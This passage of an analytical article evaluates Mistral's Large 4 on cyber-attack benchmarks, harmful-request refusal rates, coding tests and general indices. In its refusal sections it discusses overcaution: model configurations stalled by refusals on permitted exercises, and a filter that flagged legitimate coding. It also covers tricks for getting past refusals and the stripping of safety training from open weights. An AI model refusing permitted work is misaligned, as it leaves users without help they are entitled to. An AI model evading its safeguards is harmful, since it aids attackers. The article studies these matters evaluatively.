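(3 × 51 − 82) / 2 ≈ 36

This would mean Large 4 is much better at memory flaws in C and C++ than at auditing web applications. The estimate mixes results from two versions of the model, so the real figure could be several points higher or lower.

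### Cybench

Cybench has 40 exercises from security competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text called the "flag". The preview's score of 93% corresponds to solving 37 of the 40. Mistral calls this one of the highest scores reported for an open-weight model.

In one example listed by Stanford AIMS Lab, the solver reconstructs the two secret numbers behind an encryption key and uses them to decrypt the flag. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.75 on it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.5 and Claude 3 Opus zero. All three date from 2024, when Cybench could still separate strong models from weak ones. It does so less well for a model that fails only three exercises, since each is worth 2.5 points. Contestants also tend to publish their solutions, and at least one exercise comes from a 2023 competition, so Large 4 may have been trained on some of the answers.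 The score shows that Large 4 has a solid grasp of standard techniques, but it is weak evidence of how the model compares with current rivals.

### Attacking without the source code

Large 4 did much worse on a test that resembles an outside attack. BB Arena (2026) gives each model 100 practice websites and web services without their source code or any hints. Each exercise has four steps, from the first break to the end of a chain of attacks, and counts as solved only if the model proves it completed all four. The operator keeps the exercises private and uses the same harness for every model.

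In the results of 25 November, Large 4 solved 3 of the 100 exercises and ranked 19th among 20 configurations. The date suggests that the released version was tested. The best model, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. Among the open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21, MiMo-V2.6-Pro 12 and GLM-5.3 8. Large 4 completed 80 of the 400 individual steps, while a smaller Xiaomi model completed 86 but solved twice as many exercises. Large 4 seems to complete some steps of an exercise fairly often but rarely all of them.

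The full run also cost more with Large 4 than with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It came to $104, or about $35 per solved exercise, compared with $33, or $1.59 per solved exercise.

BB Arena's operator sells exercises of this kind for training AI models, so it benefits if developers think their models need more practice, but that gives it no obvious reason to rank Mistral below DeepSeek. The result is compatible with the Cyber Index, because reading and repairing source code takes different skills from probing an unfamiliar website over many steps. If anything, the result supports the estimate that Large 4 is less impressive on web applications.

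Large 4 didn't refuse any of the 100 exercises, and neither did Claude Opus 5, a closed model. BB Arena left 11 configurations out of its ranking because refusals had stopped each of them in more than ten exercises. It labels models that it tested through verified cyber access, which suggests that some providers relax their rules for customers they have checked.

### What Booz Allen and Orange add

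The evidence from users is thinner than the evidence from tests. Booz Allen endorsed the model without giving figures. It also said it could adapt Large 4 to its own needs and run it for clients with strict rules about where their data may go. Booz Allen stands to earn money from such work, and Mistral published the endorsement as part of its launch.

Booz Allen has published much more about other models. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company had 18 models try to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished at first, but a cheap harness then closed the gap with the other models. This was in September, before Large 4 was available. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) explains that one of the ranking's two parts measures how well models find vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether this part is the "internal benchmark"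 in the statement about Large 4.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk, because an attacker uses a model with a harness, tools and some autonomy. The report also calls on the United States to build up its offensive and defensive AI quickly, which would mean more business for Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government. Its point about harnesses is still sound, and it applies to Large 4's results. A better harness might help the model finish more of the attacks it begins, so the fact that it solved only three exercises is weak evidence that it poses little risk.

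Orange Cyberdefense, which protects other companies' systems for a fee, is the first European managed-security company in Mistral's design-partner programme. It will help Mistral work out uses for the specialised variant, but has so far announced plans and no results. Le Monde Informatique reports that the two companies intend to run the models on European infrastructure because the work involves event logs, details of unrepaired flaws and traces of past attacks.

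According to Boursorama's *Orange Cyberdefense annonce un partenariat avec Mistral sur la cybersécurité* (2026), Orange remains "agnostic" about which AI it uses and may sign up other suppliers. Its choice of Mistral is therefore a smaller commitment, and Orange can more easily drop the model if it performs poorly. A published comparison of the variant with a rival on real penetration tests would be far more informative than either company's announcement.

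Mistral adds, without giving scores, that Large 4 proved useful in internal testing for analysing malware, deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first and writing rules that detect attacks. These are everyday tasks for defenders, and the public tests hardly cover them.

### The 96.6% refusal rate

A model that helps defenders also has to recognise requests it should decline. Mistral measured this with the cyber-related prompts from three public test sets, all of which date from 2024:

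- **JailbreakBench** contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories, one of which is malware and hacking.
- **StrongREJECT** contains 313 requests that a well-behaved model should refuse, along with a method for judging how useful an answer would be to someone with bad intentions.
- **AgentHarm** contains 110 harmful tasks, plus variations on them, for models that can use tools. Cybercrime is one of its categories.

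Mistral published these averages:

| Model | Harmful cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Large 4 (released version) | 97% |
| Large 4 (preview version) | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

The 97% figure is 96.6% rounded. At that rate, about one harmful request in 29 gets through, compared with one in 20 for the preview. Mistral says 96.6% is the highest rate it has measured among open models. But the chart leaves out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the two open models that beat Large 4 on the Cyber Index, so it doesn't show whether Large 4 is safer than they are.

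The small differences at the top of the table may not mean much either. Mistral doesn't give the number of prompts, and the hacking category in JailbreakBench has only ten. If the three sets together supplied 100 prompts, the released version and Kimi K3 would differ by three prompts. The large gap to DeepSeek V4 Pro is much harder to explain by chance.

A refusal rate is also incomplete without a measure of how often the model rejects harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index on 1 December, points out that a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score. The index combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones of the same type, and gives more weight to the refusals. Artificial Analysis also tests whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting around them, and runs open-weight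 models locally without any outside filter. Mistral writes that Large 4 does legitimate defensive work "without unnecessary refusals", but supports this only with the Cyber Index score, which doesn't show how many of the failures were refusals.

The hardest requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless, but the three test sets mostly contain requests with an obvious bad purpose. In BB Arena, Large 4 attacked 100 practice systems without refusing, which was the right response because the operator owned them. The model can't reliably tell a practice system from somebody else's website from the request alone. Its 96.6% result and its zero refusals in BB Arena are therefore consistent, and together they suggest that its response depends heavily on how a person describes the task.

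Finally, the figure applies only to the model as Mistral published it. People with the weights can remove a model's safety training, and as Maier notes, none of the refusal numbers cover copies altered this way.

### Whether defenders need such a model

Mistral justifies opening the weights by arguing that defenders need a model that won't refuse legitimate work and that nobody can withdraw during an attack. Refusals matter because defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before anyone will repair it. Mistral adds that attackers increasingly trick closed models into helping them, so the models' restrictions affect honest users most.

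There is evidence for both concerns. When Anthropic restored the two models it had suspended in June, it added a filter for requests to find vulnerabilities or write exploit code. The security company F5 (2026) reports that, in more than 99% of tests, the filter stopped the technique that had caused the suspension. F5 also reports that Anthropic acknowledged the filter flagged some legitimate coding requests. The other main examples are the suspension and Hugging Face's switch to an open model in July. Both concerns remain for customers who use Large 4 only through Mistral's API.

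The main objection is that attackers get the same model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made this case in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes the release of a highly cyber-capable model as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The study also acknowledges that open weights benefit privacy, adaptation and research. The refusals built into recent open models hardly interfered with AISI's tests.

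AISI also estimated how long defenders have to prepare. It gave models 70 short security tasks and longer attacks on simulated networks. One attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI did not test Large 4, which came out later. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

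In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interpreted a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer keep AI's offensive abilities out of the wrong hands. If that interpretation is right, it strengthens the case for giving defenders the best tools available.

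Mistral's own conduct suggests it only partly agrees. It reserves the specialised variant for vetted partners, much as Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to their strongest cybersecurity models. Mistral evidently thinks some abilities are too risky to give to everyone, but draws the line in a different place from the American companies.

The test results suggest that both the danger and the benefit of Large 4 are modest. Attackers already had better open models, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which defenders can also download, solved seven times as many of BB Arena's exercises at a third of the total cost. Large 4 is most useful to defenders whose employers or governments forbid them to run a Chinese model, a restriction few attackers face.

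## How well it writes software

Mistral has better evidence for its claims about coding than for those about cybersecurity. On two of the coding tests Mistral reported, the released version of Large 4 came first among the open-weight models compared, though by only 1 point on one and 0.4 on the other. Artificial Analysis gave it a slightly lower overall coding score than the preview, almost certainly because the firm had changed its tests in between.

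### What each test asks for

DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve, has 113 programming problems in five languages. The model gets a brief prompt and can solve the problem in many acceptable ways, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. The solutions need about five and a half times as much code as those in an older test of the SWE-bench family.

SWE-Atlas-QnA, from Scale AI, has 124 questions about how existing programs work. The model has to trace the code and explain what it does without changing any of the program's files. An answer passes only if it meets every item on a checklist. The checklists contain 1,306 items, an average of about 10.5 per question. A model that met 95% of the items, with its misses spread at random, would therefore pass about 58% of the questions.

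Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that the model completes by typing commands into a terminal. They include software engineering, machine learning, scientific computing and system administration. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives an example in which the model has to rewrite part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, so that it recognises identical networks at least 5,000 times faster. Hidden tests check both the answers and the speed. The instructions for this task are long and precise, and the model doesn't have to guess what the user wants.

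FrontierCode 2.0 does test that kind of guessing. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built it with more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects, who each spent over 40 hours per task. Its 132 tasks test whether a maintainer would accept the model's change into the project. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the model should fix both.

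On FrontierCode, a change scores zero if it fails any blocking check, which is a requirement the maintainer would insist on. A change that passes them all scores between 70% and 100%, depending on less important checks. The released version scored 19.7%, so between 20% and 28% of its attempts were good enough to accept.

### The preview and the released version

The table lists the scores that Mistral announced. A dash means that it announced none.

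| Test | Preview version | Released version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 61.7% | – |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 59.4% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 28.3% | 41% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | 19.7% |
| Coding Agent Index | 49.8% | 48% |

Terminal-Bench is the only individual test with a score for both versions. The released version scored 13 points higher than the preview, equivalent to eight or nine more of the 66 tasks, and according to Mistral it also used 30% fewer output tokens. Chance does not easily explain a gain this large. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, so each score is based on 198 attempts, and random variation between two such scores would rarely exceed nine or ten points.

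Mistral has given two different sources for the preview's score of 28.3%. In its first October announcement, it attributed the score to private testing by Artificial Analysis, but the chart it published with the weights labels it "selfreported". The figure is probably right either way, since Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 devancé d'un point par Muse Spark Open* (2026), an automated summary of an article by the French site ActuIA, reports that Artificial Analysis was showing 27% for the preview on 19 October.

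A bigger concern is that anyone can find Terminal-Bench's tasks and reference solutions online. Artificial Analysis has another model review every successful attempt and gives a zero to any that copied the answer, but this review can't detect whether a model saw the solutions in training. There is no sign that Mistral trained Large 4 on them. A gain on a private test would still be stronger evidence, but the obvious candidate, FrontierCode 2.0, only came out on 27 October.

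### How narrow the leads are

Mistral compared the released version with these open-weight rivals on both tests:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Large 4 (released version) | 41% | 19.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31% | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 21% | 17.3% |
| Beam 1.0 | 3% | 2.9% |

Large 4's one-point lead over GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench is about two of 198 attempts. On FrontierCode, the 0.4-point gap between Large 4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is about half a task. A second run could reverse either result. Large 4's place near the top on both benchmarks is more impressive, since GLM-5.3 is two points behind on FrontierCode and DeepSeek is ten points behind on Terminal-Bench. It is fair to call Large 4 one of the best open-weight models for coding, but the results only weakly support calling it the best.

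The claim also depended on timing. Two days before Mistral released the weights, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest score of any model it had tested, open or closed. Moonshot planned to publish that model's weights but had not yet done so, which let Mistral leave it out of a comparison of open-weight models.

The best closed models are much further ahead on FrontierCode 2.0. Cognition lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, more than twice Large 4's score. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 28.6%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3%.

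But Large 4 is far ahead of other Western open-weight models. Reflection AI's Beam solved almost nothing on either test, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 6% on Terminal-Bench.

### Why the index fell from 49.8% to 48%

The Coding Agent Index is the average of three tests, and Artificial Analysis has changed its composition or grading several times since it launched the index in May 2026. Version 1.5 was current when Mistral opened the preview. Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index*, the German edition of its methodology, describes that version as the equally weighted mean of DeepSWE v1.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA. The preview's scores on those three tests give exactly the figure Mistral announced:

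(61.7 + 28.3 + 59.4) / 3 = 49.8

Later in October Artificial Analysis introduced version 2.0 of the index. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the new version replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode 1.1, an earlier and easier version of Cognition's test with 100 tasks. It also reworded 127 of the checklist items in SWE-Atlas-QnA and changed the model that judges the answers. An answer must meet every item on its checklist, so small changes in how strictly answers are judged have a large effect on scores. If the share of items that a model meets drops from 95% to 94%, its expected score falls from about 58% to 52%.

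The released version's 48% almost certainly comes from version 2.0, since version 2.1 did not arrive until November. Terminal-Bench contributes 41%, so the scores on the other two tests must add up to about 103:

(3 × 48) − 41 = 103

If the model still scored 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA, its score on FrontierCode 1.1 would be about 44%. That is plausible, because Cognition lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 43.9% and Kimi K3 at 44.2% on that version. Large 4 had scored 61.7% on DeepSWE, so replacing that test with FrontierCode would have lowered its index score by about six points, while its gain on Terminal-Bench raised it by about four.

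It is also possible to estimate what the released version would have scored on the old index. Even with no improvement on DeepSWE or SWE-Atlas-QnA, the Terminal-Bench gain alone would have raised it to 54%:

(61.7 + 41 + 59.4) / 3 ≈ 54

The lower index score is therefore no evidence that three more weeks of training made the model worse at coding. Version 2.1 will have changed the score again, because it uses FrontierCode 2.0. If Large 4 scored the same 19.7% on that test and kept its other results, its index score would be around 40%. Artificial Analysis itself advises against assuming that index scores remain comparable after the tests change.

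### The weaknesses LeMagIT saw

LeMagIT based its criticism of Large 4's programming on revised tests, which could be from either the new version of the coding index or Artificial Analysis's general index. Artificial Analysis had added FrontierCode 2.0 to the general index on 27 October.

The two versions of FrontierCode offer a good explanation of what a harder test exposes. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average, and the projects are a quarter larger. Cognition reports how the scores changed:

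| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

The Chinese models trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by about 10 points on the easier version and by more than 25 on the harder one. Large 4's estimated 44% and reported 19.7% fit the same pattern, which suggests it does reasonably well on limited changes but struggles when a task affects many files and the prompt leaves requirements unstated.

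LeMagIT's criticism is fair when Large 4 is compared with Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models. But Large 4 is not unusually weak for an open-weight model, because the Chinese models' scores drop just as much on harder tasks. Cognition also seems unlikely to have designed the test to disadvantage its competitors, since its own model, SWE-2, fell from 50% to 23.9%.

### Harnesses and configurations

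The harness may also have changed between the preview and the release. In a footnote to the preview's results, Mistral wrote that Artificial Analysis had run the tests before the harness launched publicly. The footnote did not name the harness, which was probably Mistral's own coding tool. Artificial Analysis lists each combination of harness, model and settings separately, so a change in any of them could have affected the score.

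A harness controls which parts of a program the model reads, how it edits files and how much of an error message it receives, so a crucial line may reach the model in one harness but not in another.

The sources that Franzen traced for Mistral's DeepSWE chart, together with Mistral's footnote, show that the chart put results from different set-ups side by side:

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Source of the figure |
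|---|---|---|
| Large 4 (preview version) | 62% | Artificial Analysis, in a harness not yet public |
| GLM-5.3 | 61% | Reflection AI's announcement of Beam |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57% | Artificial Analysis, in OpenAI's Codex harness |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51% | Reflection AI's announcement of Beam |
| Beam | 44% | Reflection AI's announcement of Beam |

Large 4 leads GLM-5.3 by less than one problem out of 113, and the two scores come from different runs, one by Artificial Analysis and one that Reflection AI reported for its own purposes. Franzen noted that the models compare differently on DeepSWE's own leaderboard.

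There are two reasonable ways to make such a comparison. Running every model in the same harness shows how the models differ, although the harness may suit some better than others. Using the best configuration for each shows what a customer could get, but favors companies that put more effort into tuning. Mistral's chart used neither method, so it can't show that the preview was better than GLM-5.3. It is better evidence of a lead over Beam, because a gap of 18 points would probably remain in a different harness.

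Scores on FrontierCode 2.0 can depend heavily on the set-up. When Artificial Analysis ran the 132 tasks in its own harness, Stirrup, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, compared with Cognition's figure of 19.3%, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored within a point of Cognition's figures.

The harness may not account for the whole difference. Artificial Analysis tested a version of DeepSeek's model labelled 1017, apparently for 17 October, and Cognition doesn't say which version it used. Mistral used version 1017 in its Terminal-Bench chart, but its FrontierCode chart gives the 19.3% without a version number. A DeepSeek score of 28% would put Large 4's 19.7% well behind, but that comparison would be unfair too, because Large 4 might also score higher with the other harness. Nobody can tell from Mistral's chart which of the two is better at FrontierCode.

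Artificial Analysis is preparing a comparison that runs GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna in several harnesses. It should give a better idea of how much the choice of harness changes a model's score, though not Large 4's.

### What 47% fewer tokens saves

The released version's efficiency may matter more to customers than a one-point lead. Mistral says this version matched GLM-5.3 on the Coding Agent Index while using 47% fewer tokens per task on average.

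LeMagIT's *Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) said the preview's biggest flaw was the cost of running it. According to Le Fil IA, the preview used 200 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' general index, while Muse Spark Open used 110 million and scored about the same.

Coding agents use so many tokens because they work in steps. At each step the model reads the whole conversation so far, issues a command, and gets a result that makes the conversation longer. Suppose that each step adds 4,000 tokens. The model reads 4,000 tokens at the first step, 8,000 at the second and 200,000 at the fiftieth. Over n steps the total is:

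tokens read = 4,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

Over 50 steps, the model reads a total of 5.1 million tokens, although the conversation is only 200,000 tokens long. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a model that finishes in 36 steps instead of 50 reads 48% fewer tokens. Mistral's 47% figure could therefore mean that Large 4 takes a little over a quarter fewer steps than GLM-5.3, rather than that it does half as much work.

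Mistral charges its lower cached price for most of those tokens, because it has already processed them. The next table applies Mistral's prices ($0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens) to the example, assuming the model writes 1,000 tokens at each step.

| | 50 steps | 36 steps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input tokens | 4,900,000 | 2,520,000 | −49% |
| New input tokens | 200,000 | 144,000 | −28% |
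| Output tokens | 50,000 | 36,000 | −28% |
| All tokens | 5,150,000 | 2,700,000 | −48% |
| Cost | $0.59 | $0.35 | −40% |

The cost falls by a smaller percentage than the number of tokens because most of the tokens saved are the cheapest kind. Artificial Analysis also notes that token efficiency and cost differ because providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. The actual cost saving could be smaller or larger than 40%, since Mistral has not said how the 47% divides between cached input, new input and output.

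The example also uses the same prices for both runs, but GLM-5.3 has its own prices. Large 4 is cheaper per task only if its average price per token is less than about 1.9 times GLM-5.3's (1 / 0.53). Artificial Analysis publishes both the token count and the cost per task, and the cost per task is more useful to a customer choosing between the two models.

Several other things are missing from the 47% figure:

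- Tokens are not the same size in every model. Artificial Analysis counts the tokens that each provider reports, and a model with a larger vocabulary may need fewer tokens for the same program.
- A task with fewer tokens isn't always faster. The time also depends on the provider's machines and on how long the commands take to run.
- Mistral gives a percentage only for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was much cheaper to run than Large 4 in BB Arena's hacking exercises, though those are a different kind of work.
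- Developers have to check the results, and their time may cost far more than the tokens. On FrontierCode 2.0, at least 72% of Large 4's attempts contained a fault that a maintainer would not accept.

Customers who run the weights on their own machines don't pay per token, but they do have to wait for the output. For them, the 30% reduction in output tokens on Terminal-Bench is probably the more useful number. Because the released version also solved more tasks, its output tokens per solved task fell by about half:

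0.70 × (28.3 / 41) ≈ 0.48

Stanciuc reported that Mistral had made the high reasoning setting 50% more efficient. That is close to this result, but it is unclear how Mistral calculated the 50% figure.

The released version solved more Terminal-Bench tasks than the preview, with less output. This fits a May 2026 VentureBeat report that agents which used more tokens, ran longer or cost more on DeepSWE did not consistently solve more problems.

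### What human graders preferred

Mistral also had people judge the code in two comparisons it ran with Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers. The graders did not know which model had written which answer.

For the preview, professional annotators rated the answers of five models on a scale from 1 to 5. Mistral published these averages:

| Model | Average rating |
|---|---|
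| Claude Opus 5 | 4.22 |
| Large 4 (preview version) | 3.74 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.60 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.40 |

Large 4 scored 0.14 points higher than GLM-5.3 and 0.48 lower than Claude Opus 5 in the annotators' ratings. Mistral doesn't say how many answers they rated. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, it would take around 400 ratings per model to distinguish the 0.14-point lead from chance, and about 35 to distinguish the 0.48-point gap.

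For the released version, graders saw two answers to the same prompt side by side and chose the better one. Mistral reported how often they chose Large 4's:

| Opponent | Graders preferred Large 4 | Graders preferred the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 64% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% | 78% |

The number of prompts is missing here too. If there were 200, the margin of error would be about seven points, which would leave the win over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in doubt but not the other results. Large 4 came a distant second to Claude Opus 5.5, which graders preferred three and a half times as often. GPT-6 Astra was not in the comparison.

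These results don't measure how much Large 4 improved between the two versions, because the method, the opponents and perhaps the prompts all changed. They do make it more likely that Large 4 is at least as good as GLM-5.3 for ordinary coding requests. Its win over GLM-5.3 is much clearer here than in the automated tests. Graders may have noticed qualities that tests don't measure, such as readable code and a clear explanation, but they can also overlook a bug that a test would catch.

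Maier points out that many of Large 4's results, including the Surge comparisons, come from Mistral itself or from evaluations it commissioned. Maier also mentions another human evaluation, run internally by Mistral, which compared Large 4 only with GLM-5.3.

Independent developers do not appear to have published much controlled testing of the released version. Such testing could take place on Open Math OS, a research workspace from the SAIR Foundation that added Large 4 in November, according to Maier. Approved teams of mathematicians can use it there alongside Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with the same tools, including the proof-checking language Lean. A software company could run a similar trial on its own private code, which none of these models will have been trained on, and measure how many changes its developers accept and what each one costs.

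## General ability, images, finance and law

The broadest independent measure of Large 4's general ability is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On *Mistral*, Artificial Analysis' page comparing the company's models, the preview version scores 25, and the released version scores 26 at its high reasoning setting and 23 at medium. Medium 3.5, which Mistral released only six months before the preview, scores 5, so Large 4 is a big improvement by Mistral's own standards.

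### What the index combines

Version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine tests:

- Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode-AA 2.0, which test coding
- Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, scientific research carried out in a terminal
- AA-Briefcase v1.1, office work that a model does as an agent
- AutomationBench-AA, tasks that span several business applications
- GDP.pdf, reasoning about professional documents
- HLE-Diamond, hard questions of knowledge and reasoning
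- CritPt v2, research-level physics
- AA-Omniscience v1.1, factual knowledge and the tendency to make things up

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June and its successor, GLM-5.3, now scores 32, almost certainly because Artificial Analysis has made the tests harder.

The coding gain alone could explain why the released version scores one point higher than the preview. If the nine tests count equally, 13 more points on Terminal-Bench add about 1.4 points to the index (13 / 9). Because the scores are rounded, the actual increase could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. The average score on the other eight tests therefore barely changed, and may have fallen slightly. The extra training did make the model faster, which now takes 20 minutes on an average index task, down from nearly 40.

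### Behind the Chinese models

The next table combines the scores from Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weight models with the scores of two closed models. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4: offen, europäisch, nicht vorn* (2026) listed these two closed models as the leaders on 29 October.

| Model | Origin | Index score | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (closed) | US | 59 | not published | not published |
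| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | US | 58 | not published | not published |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Tencent Hy4 | China | 35 | 774 billion | 50 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 33 | 552 billion | 16 billion |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 32 | 753 billion | 40 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | US | 31 | 594 billion | 17 billion |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | 30 | 1 trillion | 42 billion |
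| Ling 3.1 Flash | China | 30 | 560 billion | 25 billion |
| Large 4 (released version) | France | 26 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion |
| Qwen3.8 27B | China | 20 | 27 billion | all |
| Beam 1.0 | US | 18 | 501 billion | 23 billion |

The leading closed models have changed since then. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had entered the index in second place and that Google's Gemini 4 Neon had slightly improved on Gemini 4 Carbon. Large 4 is more than 30 points behind the best closed models.

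Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, on 23 October, six days before Mistral released Large 4's weights. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth among all models and expected it to lead the open-weight ones. Seven open-weight models in the table now score higher than Large 4, so Mistral's description of Large 4 as one of the world's most capable open models looks generous. In early November, Maier ranked Large 4 tenth among 23 open and closed models.

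Small gaps in this table mean little, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 points in KIberblick's list and 33 in the newer comparison, though the model apparently hadn't changed. The six-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Large 4 is harder to dismiss. On the day of the preview, LeMagIT wrote that Large 4 came close to the big Chinese models, which is about right if we exclude Kimi K3.1 Pro, which hadn't been released yet.

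Large 4 also scores lower for its size than its competitors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has about half as many total parameters and uses a third as many per token, yet scores seven points higher. Qwen3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a single powerful GPU, comes within six points of Large 4.

Artificial Analysis has a second general measure, the Progress Index, which estimates a model's ability from its results across many tests. Its *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* lists twelve models by this measure, all Chinese, with scores from 318 to 341. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the highest. Large 4 isn't on the list, but neither is Inkling 2 Small, so its absence is only weak evidence of a low score.

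### Whether it is the strongest open-weight model from outside China

Mistral's case was strong on 6 October. Reflection AI's Beam scores 18 on the current index, seven points below the preview. On 15 October Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a mixture of experts with 816 billion parameters. The title of Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), did not rule out a better European model. But Le Fil IA's October report put Muse Spark Open one point ahead of the preview in its headline.

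That result predates Artificial Analysis's 27 October change to the index, so it doesn't settle how Muse Spark Open compares with the released version. A one-point difference would be too small to choose between them anyway. Large 4 is far better on Terminal-Bench, while Muse Spark Open did better on legal work. On 29 October, Nolan reported Mistral's claim to have the best open model built in the West. The claim was plausible, but Mistral had at least one serious competitor.

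A week later, on 5 November, the American company Thinking Machines launched Inkling 2 Small, which scored 31. Artificial Analysis wrote in *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that the model would become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released. Thinking Machines kept them closed at first, and said in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it intended to publish them the following week, after outside safety tests and red-teaming. Maier could therefore still call Large 4 the strongest open-weight model from outside China on 9 November.

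The weights of Inkling 2 Small appear to have come out since. Artificial Analysis now includes it in its comparison of downloadable models, and other companies, including Together AI and Nebius, offer it on their own servers. It leads Large 4 by five points on this index and has taken the title from it. Large 4 is still the strongest European open-weight model in the comparison.

Inkling 2 Small does worse than the released version of Large 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, scoring 13% against 41%. It also uses about 150,000 output tokens per index task, four times as many as its predecessor.

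### Locating objects in images

Mistral's boldest claim for the preview was that it beat even closed models at visual grounding. Maier traces the claim to the Dense 200 test, on which Mistral reported 42% for Large 4 and 41% for GPT-6 Astra.

If the test consists of 200 images, as its name suggests, and each one counts as right or wrong, the lead is two images. The lead that a model needs before chance becomes an unlikely explanation is roughly:

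lead = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

- p is the share of items that the models typically get right.
- n is the number of items.

With p at 0.42 and n at 200, the result is nearly 10 percentage points. Establishing a one-point lead would take about 19,000 images.

The formula treats the two results as independent, but both models were tested on the same images, and many of the same ones were probably hard for both. That makes the comparison more precise, but not enough to support this claim. Even if the models disagreed on only ten images, a two-image lead would mean that Large 4 got six of them right and GPT-6 Astra four, which could easily happen by chance. If Mistral scored every object separately, there would be more than 200 items, but one confusing image can cause a model to get many objects wrong.

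Matching GPT-6 Astra would still be a good result for an open-weight model. But both models got more than half of the test wrong, so a factory that uses the model to count parts in a photograph should check the answers.

### Business workflows and finance

AutomationBench tests whether a model can do office tasks that involve several programs. Shepard and Salimans (2026) based it on patterns they saw at Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications. A single task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service. The model has to work out which commands each program accepts, follow a written company policy and enter the correct data in each program. The tasks come from sales, marketing, operations, customer support, finance and human resources.

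Mistral used 657 of these workflows to support its claim that the preview could run general-purpose agents. A one-point lead is a difference of six or seven workflows. For models that complete about half the workflows, a convincing lead would be a little over five points.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version, AutomationBench-AA, and includes the result in the index. Scores on it can rise very quickly. Inkling Small scored 5%, and its successor, Inkling 2 Small, scored 46%.

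Mistral cited a test named Finance Agent to support its claim to lead open models in finance. This is probably Vals AI's benchmark, in which a model searches company filings to answer the kind of questions a junior analyst might get. The original version has 537 questions, so a lead would need to be about six points to be convincing. Vals AI has since revised the test, and the version Mistral used may have a different number of questions.

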